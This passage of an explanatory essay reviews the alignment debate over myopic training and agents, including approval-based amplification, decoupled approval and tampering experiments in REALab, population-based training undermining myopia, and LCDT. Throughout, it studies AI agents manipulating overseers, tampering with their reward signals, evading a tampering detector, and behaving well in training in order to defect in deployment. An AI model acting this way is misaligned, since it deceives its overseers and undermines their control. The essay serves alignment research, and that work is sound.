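An overseer that predicted propaganda was coming, but not what it would say, couldn't tell whether the propaganda was part of what would make the book sell. Ngo also considers an overseer whose forecasts are too vague to reproduce anything persuasive. It would be safe from manipulation but would struggle with tasks that depend on details. To train an agent to build a rocket in simulation, it would have to recognise the right nuts and bolts months before anyone used them. Ngo thinks engineering generally depends more on exact details than persuasion does, so forecasts detailed enough for building rockets are probably detailed enough to reproduce propaganda. He does not rule out forecasts that are detailed enough for one but not the other.

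The example applies only if the system's writing can persuade the overseer. A person reading propaganda may recognise it and lower the rating, and an overseer much more capable than the writer should do so more often. Ngo assumes that the overseer can't predict which inputs will manipulate it, since otherwise it could penalise them under either kind of training.

### Small errors in reward and approval

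Shah's main argument for myopic training is that small errors in a reward can favour catastrophic outcomes, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. Most simple rewards make it useful for a capable agent to gain resources or avoid being switched off, because these help with almost any long-term goal. An agent trained on approval is rewarded for such actions only if the overseer approves of them. Shah's example is a boat-racing game in which an agent trained on points learned to drive in circles instead of finishing the race. A person rating the agent's actions would not have approved of the circling.

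Shah granted that a person handing out rewards would probably have stopped the boat too. He therefore rests his claim on people, who he thinks are better at giving approval than rewards. Ngo thought this was true only of tasks where people already know what the agent should do. When an agent has to find a new strategy, people can recognise a good result much more easily than they can judge the moves that lead to it. He also questioned what counts as a small error, because a slight flaw in how the overseer forms its judgements can distort its ratings in a huge number of states.

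Turner sided with Shah. He expected an agent rewarded for giving him a fun day to end up taking over the world instead. If the agent needed his approval for each action, he thought, it could carry out a dangerous plan only if many separate judgements all favoured it. Ngo answers in *Many quasi-independently predicted approval judgments must cohere into a dangerous policy* that these judgements aren't separate. An overseer who wants a competitive agent has to rate actions by how much they help to reach valuable states, and power helps with that. The overseer could refuse to approve of gaining unauthorised power, but a reward could also penalise it if the overseer were equally able to notice it.

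Suppose an agent acquires a password that later helps it deceive the overseer, who doesn't notice. If γ is above 0, the high reward at the end reinforces taking the password. If the overseer instead rates each action when it happens, taking the password is rewarded only for the value the overseer saw in it at the time. Demski made a similar point about the berry-collecting agent, which gains no approval for building infrastructure to fool its judge, while a far-sighted agent could expect to benefit from it. This advantage of approval disappears if the overseer approves of acquiring passwords in general because they tend to be useful.

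Shah also thought Ngo had the wrong overseer in mind. Amplification and debate are meant to keep the overseer more capable than the agent. In debate, for example, the judge and one debater can together be seen as overseeing the other debater. People use the agent rather than the overseer because the overseer is too slow. The agent can still produce ideas that nobody has had, provided the overseer would have reached them with enough time. If the agent were more capable than its overseer, Shah would expect myopic training to be at most slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

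Ngo answered that he had mainly been considering a more intelligent overseer too. The remaining question between them was whether people can rate an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb. For instance, most people reject killing one person to save five with the organs, and he doubted that they reach this judgment by comparing outcomes. Ngo wanted to see how this would work for something like superhuman Go, where people have few reliable intuitions about individual moves. He thought the answer would depend on what happens during amplification, which neither of them could observe at the scale they were discussing.

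### Waiting until the end before rating each step

Shah suggested that the overseer could rely less on forecasting by letting the agent finish, looking at everything that happened, and only then rating each action. In the email example, the overseer would read the reply before rating the email. Training would still use γ = 0, because each rating would reinforce only the action it was for. Ngo calls this *semi-myopia* and considers it an interesting direction.

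However, semi-myopia can again reward manipulation. Suppose an agent spends four steps misleading the overseer into thinking that the fifth has produced something wonderful. An overseer who rates each step immediately may give the first one a poor score, as the client did in the flattery example. An overseer who waits until the end has already been misled, and rates all four steps highly because they seem to have led to a good result. The agent no longer needs a discount rate above zero to be rewarded for manipulation, because the overseer's rating of each step already includes credit for the later result.

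Shah responded that developers who fear manipulation over some number of steps should rate the agent's steps before it takes that many. They can set the delay separately for each task. They might wait an hour for a reply before rating an email, but give ratings after every message in a long negotiation. Ngo thought that stopping early would not be enough, because of the forecasts in the novel example. He also pointed out that one can't claim that myopia protects against long manipulative plans and then defend its competitiveness by letting the overseer see the whole trajectory.

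They had partly been using different definitions. Semi-myopia counts as myopia if the term means that the agent does not assign credit across steps, but not if it means that an action's rating doesn't depend on its observed effects. Only myopia in the second sense does much to prevent manipulation over several steps. The same trade-off has since come up for MONA, whose guarantees may weaken towards those of ordinary reinforcement learning as approval depends more on achieved outcomes, according to *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026).

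### Imitation, and how far an error spreads

Hubinger objected that Ngo's manipulation argument does not apply to imitative amplification, where nobody judges what M's answer would achieve. Propaganda scores well only if the human would have written it, however persuasive it is. Ngo called this a reasonable point and added it to his essay, but he kept his conclusion because he did not expect imitative amplification to compete with other methods.

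Hubinger also thought that the useful form of Ngo's conversion would remove what he liked about imitation. If HCH revisited M's earlier answers and corrected its evaluations of them, it would be judging M's outputs, as in approval-based amplification, and training would no longer approach HCH.

Demski was not satisfied with calling this myopia, because one could train a model with γ = 0 to copy a far-sighted reinforcement learner's choices, one at a time, and get the same far-sighted behaviour. Based on Shah's argument, he suggested instead that a useful notion of myopic training should pick out training in which small errors in the objective are unlikely to cause huge errors in the outcome.

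For a model imitating a trusted HCH, the test depends on whether errors spread through the tree. Demski thought independent errors in the answers to different questions would be fine, but a wrong conclusion about human values, for example, could influence a great many other answers. He considered errors that spread this way as bad as those of far-sighted reinforcement learning. He did not know how to turn the test into a definition.

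In the four-level tree of 40 people from earlier, a mistake by one person at the bottom can reach only the three people directly above, and each of them has a chance to catch it. But if M has learned a mistaken idea about human values, every copy of M that the human consults may repeat it, and the human may see no disagreement that would reveal it. Iterated amplification then trains M on answers built from those copies. The toy tasks of 2018 had no equivalent of a mistaken value that affects every question, so the small errors that built up there are weak evidence about the case that worried Demski.

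### When an agent can change its own scores

The conversion formula assumes, as Ngo says, that ratings reach the learning algorithm exactly as the overseer gave them. Without that assumption, the equivalence fails. The formula subtracts the approval that the overseer would honestly give at the next step, but an agent that can alter its scores receives the altered score, which the subtracted approval no longer cancels.

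For example, suppose an agent earns 0.9 at each step by working, and a device two steps away stores its scores. Walking there earns only 0.2 a step, but interfering with the device adds 10 to every score from then on. A far-sighted agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 values an extra 10 at every step at 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, or 81 if it starts two steps from now, so it walks to the device. A myopic agent keeps working, because walking earns less now and it ignores later scores. But if the device is within reach, the myopic agent interferes with it too, since the extra 10 arrives at once.

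Ngo thought this difference would rarely matter in practice, though he called his reasoning very speculative. He argued that an agent exploring at random is very unlikely to discover how to rewrite its own training code, at least if developers take basic precautions. If an agent does find a way, it probably did so knowingly, and developers should have prevented it from wanting to rewrite the code.

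Ngo was also one of the researchers at DeepMind who tested such tampering the same year. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, assume that an action can add some amount to the agent's next score, and that this amount is the same whichever action the score is about. If an agent receives feedback on the action it has just taken, an action that tampers raises its own score. Their method, *decoupled approval*, separates the two:

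1. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, one to take and one to ask about.
2. It takes the first.
3. The overseer rates the second as a choice for the state the agent was in.
4. Training with γ = 0 makes the second action more or less likely, depending on the score.

The paper includes a small example with two actions. The desired action has a true approval of 1. The other action, tampering, has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next score. The last column below assumes that the agent currently tampers 20% of the time, which adds 2 to each action's average score.

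| Action | True approval | Score for the action taken | Average score for the queried action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Tampering | 0 | 10 | 2 |

Ordinary approval training favours tampering by 9 points, while decoupled approval favours the desired action by 1 point, which is the true difference. Uesato and colleagues prove that when decoupled approval is used with *policy gradients*, which directly adjust the probability of each action, the expected update is the same as it would be without tampering.

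Uesato and colleagues' version based on Q-learning, which learns a value for each action, needed an extra correction. When a policy leans towards tampering, the agent tampers more and also requests feedback on tampering more, so these requests tend to coincide with inflated scores. The correction makes larger updates for actions on which the agent rarely requests feedback. They ran each method 100 times on the small example and counted the runs in which the learned values favoured the desired action more than 80% of the time. This happened in 98 runs with the correction, 15 without it, and none when the agent received feedback on the action it had taken.

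They also generated 1,000 small problems at random, each with ten states and four actions. An agent succeeded if it earned more than 80% of the true reward earned by the agent that supplied the approval. With policy gradients, decoupled approval succeeded on every problem and ordinary approval on 35%.

### Apples and movable scores

The larger experiments used the simulated 3D platform described in *REALab* (2020). Standard simulations give an agent no way to corrupt its feedback, so they can't show whether it would. This platform stores each score as the distance between two simulated blocks, which the agent can push or throw. Moving one block corrupts the next score, while moving the other corrupts every later score.

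In the main task, small apples worth 1 point lie around a large room, and a large apple worth 10 is behind a locked door. Standing on a sensor unlocks the door. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if a stored score ever differed from the true one by more than 10. The simulated overseer neither rewarded tampering nor tried to discourage it.

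| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a tampering penalty | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL with scores it cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a reasonable baseline. Agents trained on ordinary approval with γ = 0 tampered far less than the ordinary RL agent, but still much more than the baseline. They gathered apples as intended until they came across the blocks, threw or carried the blocks to get a high score, and then went back to the apples. They did not go out of their way to create later opportunities to tamper. Standard algorithms can therefore learn to tamper even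 with myopic feedback, if the agent comes across an opportunity on the way to performing well.

In these results, switching from ordinary RL to myopic approval reduced tampering by more than 50 percentage points, and decoupling reduced it by another 12 to 14. The switch changed the discount rate and also replaced rewards with approval. The main results average only two training runs per agent, and the ordinary RL results varied by 20% across three runs. Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising about how much myopia helps. A single high-level instruction could set off a long series of smaller actions that tamper with the feedback, and a short horizon would not prevent that.

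The results for the agent with the penalty are relevant to Ngo's point that a reward can punish bad behaviour as well as approval can. The researchers trained a detector on examples of tampering, and it caught all the tampering by an agent it had not seen before. But the agent trained against the detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes. In a second task, the overseer's approval did take tampering into account, and agents trained on ordinary approval tampered in only 1% of episodes. That overseer had learned from the true scores as well as the corrupted ones, so the two results don't show that approval works better than a penalty when both rely on equally good detection.

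The guarantee for decoupled approval also requires tampering to raise all scores equally, which manipulating a person doesn't do. In the earlier example, Arthur's manipulation raised Hugh's rating of manipulation and lowered his rating of doing nothing. Independent queries would favour doing nothing only while Arthur manipulated Hugh less than about 41% of the time, the same threshold as before. Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandizing*. They suspect that their method may still work when an agent is unlikely enough to choose these actions, but left this to future work.

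None of this tests Ngo's objection about the effort oversight takes. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so no overseer had to judge actions without having seen how such actions turn out. Decoupling would make a human overseer's job even harder, because they would have to rate actions the agent never took.

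## Whether short-sighted training produces a short-sighted model

Ngo and Shah disagreed about whether rating each step separately makes training safer, but neither expected it to make a model think only one step ahead. Shah understood Demski to agree with them on the second point. Hubinger's plan requires a myopic model, but he doesn't count on a discount factor of zero (γ = 0) to produce one, so he wants an overseer to inspect the model's thinking. He still requires myopic training for imitative amplification, because a model rewarded for later results would no longer be learning only to imitate.

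One reason for their doubt is that an overseer's approval can depend on predicted long-term effects. Suppose an overseer rates business advice by how much it should help the company over the next five years. A model that works out the five-year consequences will be good at earning those ratings, so training will reinforce its planning even with γ = 0. The model can then choose outputs for their distant effects, and it may come to use that ability for its own aims. Ngo expected that a model could develop myopic thinking, whatever that turns out to be, just as well under far-sighted training.

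Another reason is that giving no reward for later effects doesn't discourage a model from seeking them, unless seeking them lowers its present rating. This is the reasoning behind Carlsmith's gold-coin example. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) similarly distinguishes removing an incentive for a behaviour from prohibiting it, since the behaviour may still occur incidentally.

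### Optimising through some paths and not others

Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) treats myopia as one kind of partial agency. A *partial agent* uses only some of the paths by which it could affect its goal, while a full agent would use them all. Hubinger's agent that fits its beliefs to the weather without trying to change the weather is partial in this sense. A myopic agent is partial because it ignores the paths that run through later steps.

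Game theory has a version of this short-sightedness. Let U(a, b) be a player's payoff, where *a* is how the player behaves and *b* is how the other players expect the player to behave. If they know the player's strategy x, the payoff is U(x, x), so changing x affects the payoff through both arguments. The usual way of finding an equilibrium counts only the effect through *a*. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Suppose a driver who goes straight slightly more often loses 2 points in crashes but gains 3 because the opponents learn to swerve. Going straight more often is then the better choice overall, but a driver who counts only the direct effect goes straight less often. Demski reports that a colleague calls ignoring the effect on expectations a *stop-gradient*, after the practice of blocking a training signal from passing through part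 of a network.

Demski then asks whether a network trained on one question at a time would learn to manipulate its own later questions. Suppose a slightly worse answer to question 1 would make question 2 much easier. The table gives invented losses for different parts of the network, and lower is better.

| What the part does | Loss on question 1 | Loss on question 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulates, then answers the easier question | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
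| Answers question 1 accurately while others manipulate | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Answers accurately when nobody manipulates | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The parts in the second row benefit from the manipulation without taking on the loss it requires, and Demski compares them to parasites. Training strengthens them and weakens the manipulators, until the manipulators have too little influence to keep question 2 easy. The network ends up with a loss of 0.8, although it could have had 0.4 if all its parts had manipulated. Reinforcement learning with γ above 0 can avoid this, because it passes credit for the easy second question back to whatever made it easy.

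One reader attributed the effect to the assumption, built into many learning algorithms, that training examples are independent. Demski replied that the argument also works for Solomonoff induction, which makes no such assumption. This idealised predictor weighs every computable hypothesis by how well it has predicted so far, and a hypothesis that leaves the manipulation to others still gains weight relative to one that manipulates.

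"Partial Agency" tentatively concludes that selection processes reward partial agency by default. Abram Demski had previously assumed almost the opposite, that any attempt to build a partial agent would have to fight immense pressure towards full agency. To learn, a system has to try roughly the same thing many times and get feedback each time, and whatever separates one try from the next also limits which outcomes an action can get credit for.

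This would help anyone who wants a myopic model, but the argument relies on competition between the parts of the network. Demski notes that it may fail if training produces an *inner optimiser*, a part that runs its own search towards a goal. All the credit then goes to one coherent structure, and few other parts have the information needed to exploit its strategy. An inner optimiser need not be far-sighted, but it could have longer-term values and still give short-sighted answers throughout training.

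A commenter thought that full agents might also be simpler for training to find, since ignoring some of the effects of one's actions is mathematically rather strange. Demski agreed but answered that if training penalises manipulation, manipulators eventually lose, however common they are at first. This holds only as long as the rules of the game stay intact. Another commenter doubted that partial agency would survive in powerful systems, either because it would handicap them too much or because they would get their power from inner optimisers.

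A short horizon also does not stop a model from pursuing its goal in the wrong way within a single step. A model that wants a low stored loss value could produce an output that exploits a flaw in the computer and overwrites that value. It would be perfectly myopic, but it would be changing the world to fit its answer. One participant would have been very surprised to see this, because a model needs a complicated picture of its own hardware before it can care about a memory location. Another described how it might happen gradually. A model that wants to give accurate answers could notice that accuracy always coincides with a certain value in memory, and its goal could shift from accuracy to that value. Demski accepted that myopia may be a weaker condition than optimising in only one direction.

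### Why acting is harder to learn than predicting

In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), Demski proposes that learning would favour partial agents because credit is easier to assign for predictions than for actions. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it rains, a higher number would have been better. But if someone takes an umbrella and has a mediocre day, they don't know how the day would have gone without it.

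Demski calls this difference the *gradient gap*. Learning algorithms often close it by first learning to predict. In *actor-critic* methods, a critic predicts the total future reward and an actor chooses actions. If the critic's estimate rises from 5 to 7 after an action, the actor becomes more likely to repeat that action. Other methods split experience into episodes and assume that nothing in one episode affects the reward in another.

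Demski conjectures that whatever a learner uses to close the gap always makes the learner myopic in some way, so that no learning process rewards full agency. He calls the essay "slightly crazy" and says he doesn't hold the conjecture with high probability. Policy-gradient methods may be a counterexample, because they can credit a reward to every action that came before it and rely on the noise to average out. As far as he could tell, though, this works only if the learner keeps returning to the same situations.

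Even if the conjecture is true, it gives little support to the proposals discussed here. Per-step myopia is a much stronger condition than "some form of myopia", which could mean a horizon of one chess game or one year. An actor trained on a critic's forecasts can learn to prepare for anything the critic can predict, even though the critic learned from one prediction at a time.

Evolution doesn't need to predict how well an organism will do, because the organism's actual reproduction is the feedback. Demski thinks evolution is myopic too, in that it favours genes that help their carriers even at a cost to the whole population. One commenter on "Partial Agency" argued that evolutionary algorithms would tend to produce non-myopic models, but later withdrew the argument. A year later, Krueger and colleagues found far-sighted behaviour in learners selected by a partly evolutionary method.

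### Myopic learners that cooperated with their future selves

Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that a system causes in the data it will later receive. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They say that an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the score, and *hidden* from a learner if the learner wouldn't learn that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited training and capacity. Setting the discount factor γ to zero is meant to hide incentives to influence the future.

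To check whether it does, they built a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the total discounted reward only when γ is above 0.5. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. An agent with γ = 0 should defect, and it fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

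Agents trained with REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, and γ = 0 passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many agents in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of agents from the best 20%. Although each agent still learned with γ = 0, agents in large populations often failed the test, and did so more often when the intervals were short. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent that does well, and frequent selection gives it more chances to be copied.

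Part of the explanation is that selection operates over a longer period than the agents consider. An agent that has been cooperating has a better reward by the end of the interval, so it survives. But agents also failed when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happened because cooperating now correlates with a higher reward now, since an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step.

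They tested the two explanations separately. To isolate the longer period, they replaced the population method with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised total reward over the interval. The agent then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. To isolate the correlation, they used Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer layer. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

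If each action were equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, defecting would average a reward of 0 and cooperating −0.5, and the agent would learn to defect. But the agent's current action is correlated with its previous one, because it goes through periods of mostly cooperating and periods of mostly defecting. In the extreme case, where it always repeats its previous action, cooperating averages 0 and defecting −0.5, so the agent can learn to cooperate. Uesato and colleagues had to correct for a similar correlation in their own Q-learning agents.

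A second test used prediction instead of rewards. The learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both was 0. If it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable at the next step. Such a prediction raised the expected squared error by at least 0.25 now but lowered the error later. Ordinary training passed this test too, and population-based training often failed it.

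As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. This brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten learners and selection after every step.

Short-sighted training did not produce a short-sighted model in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones and affected whether that type of reader came back. In 20 runs, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and by more. When compared with ordinary recommenders of the same accuracy, they caused more change only above 60% accuracy. Krueger and colleagues built the feedback effects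 into the simulation, so the runs don't show how strong these effects are among real readers.

The experiments show that a developer can't confirm myopic behaviour just by checking the value of γ. They are weaker evidence about myopic thinking. The policy in the prisoner's dilemma was a single number, the tendency to defect, so it couldn't represent the future. Training shaped it to give up immediate reward for later reward. If a larger model made the same trade, a developer would still have to find out whether it was planning.

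### The button, case by case

In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mark Xu and Hubinger consider agents that have beliefs about who they are and how their choices relate to other agents' choices, which Krueger and colleagues' agents did not have. They find several reasons why such an agent might act as if it cared about the future even if it cares only about its present reward. In their example, they want an agent that always presses the button from earlier, which gives +1 now and −10 in the next episode.

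The first case depends on *superrationality*, the idea that agents who reason alike should choose as if they were choosing for all of them. An agent may realise that its predecessor faced the same button and thought about it the same way. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, so it gets 0. Refraining is therefore 9 points better for the present agent, even if it doesn't care what happens to its successor. The Q-learning agents cooperated because of a similar correlation, without reasoning about it.

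In training, refraining corresponds to behaving well for a later payoff. It is unclear what that payoff would be. It might be continued existence, if a large training update would otherwise change the model beyond recognition, or it might be deployment, which would be unlikely for any one copy but enormously valuable to it.

An agent that doesn't know where it is in time could also refrain from pressing. Suppose pressing gives +1 immediately but takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, including the one that pressed if it is already past that point. If the agent assigns probability *p* to being past step 1,000, pressing is worth 1 − 10*p*, so it refrains when *p* is above 10%.

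Xu and Hubinger give a second example of this kind, with two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both get 1 if they cooperate and −1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Suppose there is a 50% chance that their actions are swapped before the rewards are given. A lone defector then expects (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, and so does the player who cooperated. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, since it gives 1 instead of 0.5 against a cooperator and 0.5 instead of −1 against a defector, even though neither player has become less selfish. A model that can't tell training from deployment may be in a similar position and behave well in both because it doesn't know which it is in.

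In the next case, an agent chooses between two buttons. STOP gives it +1 and ends everything, while DEFERENCE gives it −1 and gives the agent in the previous episode +10. The agent might press STOP, but its predecessor could have simulated it to decide whether to let it exist. The agent could be that simulation, in which case pressing DEFERENCE improves its chances of existing. Philosophers call problems of this type *counterfactual muggings*. A deployed model that reasoned like this might keep serving the values of an earlier version of itself because that version would not otherwise have let it exist.

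The last case needs no unusual reasoning. An agent whose only goal is to leave the button alone is completely myopic, and it will leave the button alone. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so myopia alone never shows that a model is safe. In particular, a model could have the myopic goal of doing well in training. Xu and Hubinger think this is unlikely in practice because the goal is more complicated than most training objectives, and they don't expect a series of small changes, each improving performance, to lead to it.

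One proposed remedy is a deliberately "dumb" decision theory. An agent using it would defect against copies of itself, break any deal with agents it can't affect, never wonder who it is, refuse counterfactual muggings, and never turn itself into a different kind of agent. *Causal decision theory* (CDT), which judges an action only by what it causes, meets most of these conditions. It fails the last one because a CDT agent can often do better by becoming an agent that keeps deals with agents it can't affect.

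A commenter compared the plan to crocodile wrestling, where the wrestler holds the jaws shut because the muscles that open them are much weaker than the ones that close them. The commenter added that an agent that always thinks it knows who it is might be confident that it lives in a simulation. Another commenter was more optimistic about present training methods, arguing that policy gradients should push a reward-seeking model to defect in most of these problems if it meets similar ones in training. The exception would be selection between whole policies, as in population-based training. That commenter still worried about models that think they may be in a simulation, and about long-term values prevailing once a model reasons for long enough.

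### LCDT, an agent that thinks it cannot influence anyone

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) describes one such decision rule in detail. LCDT stands for "lonely causal decision theory". An agent using ordinary causal decision theory (CDT) works out what each of its actions would lead to from a diagram of causes and effects. An LCDT agent uses the same diagram, but first cuts each path from its current decision where the path reaches another agent's decision or a later decision of its own. It then models those decisions as responding to a fixed guess about what it will do now, instead of to the action it is considering. It makes these cuts only when it decides, so it can still learn that people react to it.

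One test problem in the post has an agent imitate a human several times. If the agent gets every early imitation wrong, the human will copy it in the last round, so it is certain to succeed there. Otherwise, it has a 50% chance of succeeding in the last round. If, for illustration, success is worth 1 in each of three early rounds and 10 in the last, imitating properly has an expected value of 3 + 5 = 8, while failing the early rounds on purpose is worth 10, so a CDT agent fails them on purpose. An LCDT agent assumes that it can't affect what the human does later, so it imitates properly every time.

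Another problem is closer to deceptive alignment. An agent doesn't know whether it is in training or in deployment. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the game, because an overseer catches it. Defecting in deployment earns 4. Cooperating leads to the next stage, or to 0 at the end. With one stage of each kind, an agent that defects with probability *p* can expect

p + 4p(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 5/8. The best policy therefore behaves well 3/8 of the time in the hope of reaching deployment. An LCDT agent doesn't believe it can influence the overseer, so it sees nothing to gain from behaving well in training, and it still sees 4 points for defecting in deployment. It always defects. The developers want exactly this, because they can then see the bad behaviour in training and correct it.

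LCDT severely limits what an agent can do. An LCDT agent can't ask a person to open a door, because it thinks the request would have no effect. For the same reason, it is indifferent between all its answers if a human rates them. This rules out approval-based amplification with a human rater, so the post suggests using LCDT agents mainly to simulate other systems, with HCH as the chief example. An agent that imitates HCH only has to make its output match its prediction of HCH's output, which it can do without influencing any other agent's decision.

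One of several problems raised in the comments involves an LCDT agent that can burn a kite someone is flying. The agent has to predict what the person will do next without letting its own choice affect the prediction, so it still expects them to steer the kite left or right. It must therefore either believe that burning the kite does nothing or hold contradictory beliefs about whether the kite exists. Hubinger was willing to accept the contradiction. He pointed out that it arises only when the agent makes a decision, and he didn't think it would harm an agent whose job was to simulate HCH.

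The critic also worried that such an agent would accept any amount of harm to other people for a tiny gain elsewhere, because it doesn't think it can affect them, and that it might delete itself to free up disk space. Hubinger answered that the agent would behave this way in training, where developers could see it, and that LCDT is meant to prevent hidden bad behaviour rather than all bad behaviour. An agent imitating HCH wouldn't delete itself, because HCH wouldn't.

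Hubinger found it harder to answer the objection that a detailed simulation of HCH may itself contain agents. An LCDT agent would then assume that its adjustments to the simulation couldn't affect those agents, and would misjudge what the adjustments do. Hubinger called this a real concern. He hoped the agent could simulate HCH without creating agents inside itself, but conceded that this might be impossible efficiently.

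LCDT also depends on correctly labelling what counts as an agent. If the diagram represents a person as a collection of cells, with no decision marked, LCDT has no link to cut and the agent is free to deceive that person. The agent may also make long-term plans that don't rely on influencing other agents, such as starting a factory that it expects to keep running. Whether it does depends on its fixed guess about its own future actions. If it assumes that it will do nothing after now, it won't start the factory, but it also won't start a long line of reasoning. One reader therefore thought that "myopia" was a misleading name.

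Critics of LCDT largely accepted that it removes the incentives it was designed to remove, and mostly questioned whether an LCDT agent would be useful. LCDT is the most exact description of myopic thinking to come out of this debate, although an LCDT agent ignores its effects on agents rather than its effects on the future. But the rule describes how a finished agent decides, and the LCDT post doesn't offer a training procedure that would make a network adopt it. The post suggests building the rule on top of a learned model of the world, or checking whether a trained model follows it.

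### What language models learn from the next token

Language models begin with training that is short-sighted in a particular way. In pretraining, a model reads existing text and gives a probability for each next token. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the loss is

−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

Every term uses the tokens the author wrote, whatever the model predicted. If the author wrote "rabbit" and the model gave that word only a 10% probability, the next prediction still starts from "rabbit". The model therefore can't make a later token easier to predict by predicting the present one badly. The method Demski's manipulators used can't work within a fixed training text.

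A model trained to predict the next token may still take later tokens into account. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, reuse their internal calculations at one token when they predict later ones, so training also adjusts those calculations to improve the later predictions. For example, a model could learn to choose a rhyme before it starts a line of verse, because doing so helps it predict both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

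In amplification, a step is a whole answer. A model that chooses its rhyme early or outlines a proof before writing it is planning within one step, which Hubinger's requirement allows. The same planning would count as far-sighted if a step were one token. Researchers who find a planned word in a model's internal activity learn how it writes, but not whether it has goals that extend beyond the end of the text. A model would break the requirement only if it gave a worse answer now in order to influence a later question, its user's future behaviour or its own training.

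Later training can change how far back a reward reinforces the model's outputs. When developers reward a complete answer, the reward reinforces every token in it, but the horizon is still only one answer. If they reward a whole conversation, flattery in the first reply can raise the reward through its effect on later turns, as in the business-plan example.

A model's output is also an unreliable guide to its aims, since a myopic model can write a far-sighted schemer's plans. In a reply under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, one participant distinguishes the simulator from the person or system it simulates. The simulator may have to reason about distant consequences to work out what the schemer would do next, but only to make its present prediction accurate. It has no reason to write something less accurate now to make the schemer easier to predict later.

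A useful test would let a model accept a worse prediction now for an easier one later, the kind of trade the prisoner's dilemma offered much simpler learners. If the model took the trade, researchers would still have to look inside it to see whether it had planned ahead, because a policy consisting of one number made the same kind of trade without foresight. They would also have to check how developers chose the model. If a company trains several versions on single answers and keeps the one whose users return most often, it adds an outer round of selection. This can favour versions that influence users, even if every version was trained with γ = 0.

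## Whether short-sighted parts can do long-range work safely

Even if training produced a model that compares each answer with a fixed standard and gives no weight to anything later, people would still want to use it for long-range work, such as planning an economy over decades. Yudkowsky doubted in 2021 that this combination could work. He was responding to Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), posted under the name evhub, which set out a route to safe systems built with roughly present-day methods.

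The first step in Hubinger's plan is to describe a class of agents that can do everything people want from advanced AI but never have a reason to deceive anyone. His best guess was that these would be myopic agents. Developers would then learn to recognise such agents, steer a model into the class early in training, before it can deceive anyone, and make sure further training keeps it there. Hubinger expected recognising them to be the hardest part. Yudkowsky thought the plan failed at the first step, and compared discussing the later steps to discussing what to do after belling the cat.

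### Where the foresight comes from

Yudkowsky's example is an AI that designs a system of molecular machines. The design is useful only if the machines do the right things for hours and days after somebody builds them. He argued that the work is therefore far-sighted, even if the system doing it looks like myopic HCH on the inside. A computer can plan even though its transistors contain no models of the future.

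A commenter restated this as a kind of conservation law, which Yudkowsky endorsed. According to this law, if an AI's plans succeed in bringing about particular distant consequences, the AI must have reasoned about distant consequences somewhere. Turner gave a simple argument for it. If either of two roads to a shop may be closed, someone who wants to be sure of getting there has to act differently depending on which road is closed. An ambitious plan has many more possible obstacles, and a system that carries it out reliably has to respond to each of them, possibly including its designers' attempts to shut it down.

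Hubinger accepted this and said that a competitive myopic agent would have to understand exactly how to reason about the long term. As with the fifty-year plan mentioned earlier, the model is myopic because it only tries to match HCH. Suppose the plan is for a city's flood defences, and HCH would recommend raising the sea wall in year 30. To predict this, the model may have to work out how tides and building costs lead to that date, but its objective doesn't depend on whether anyone builds the wall.

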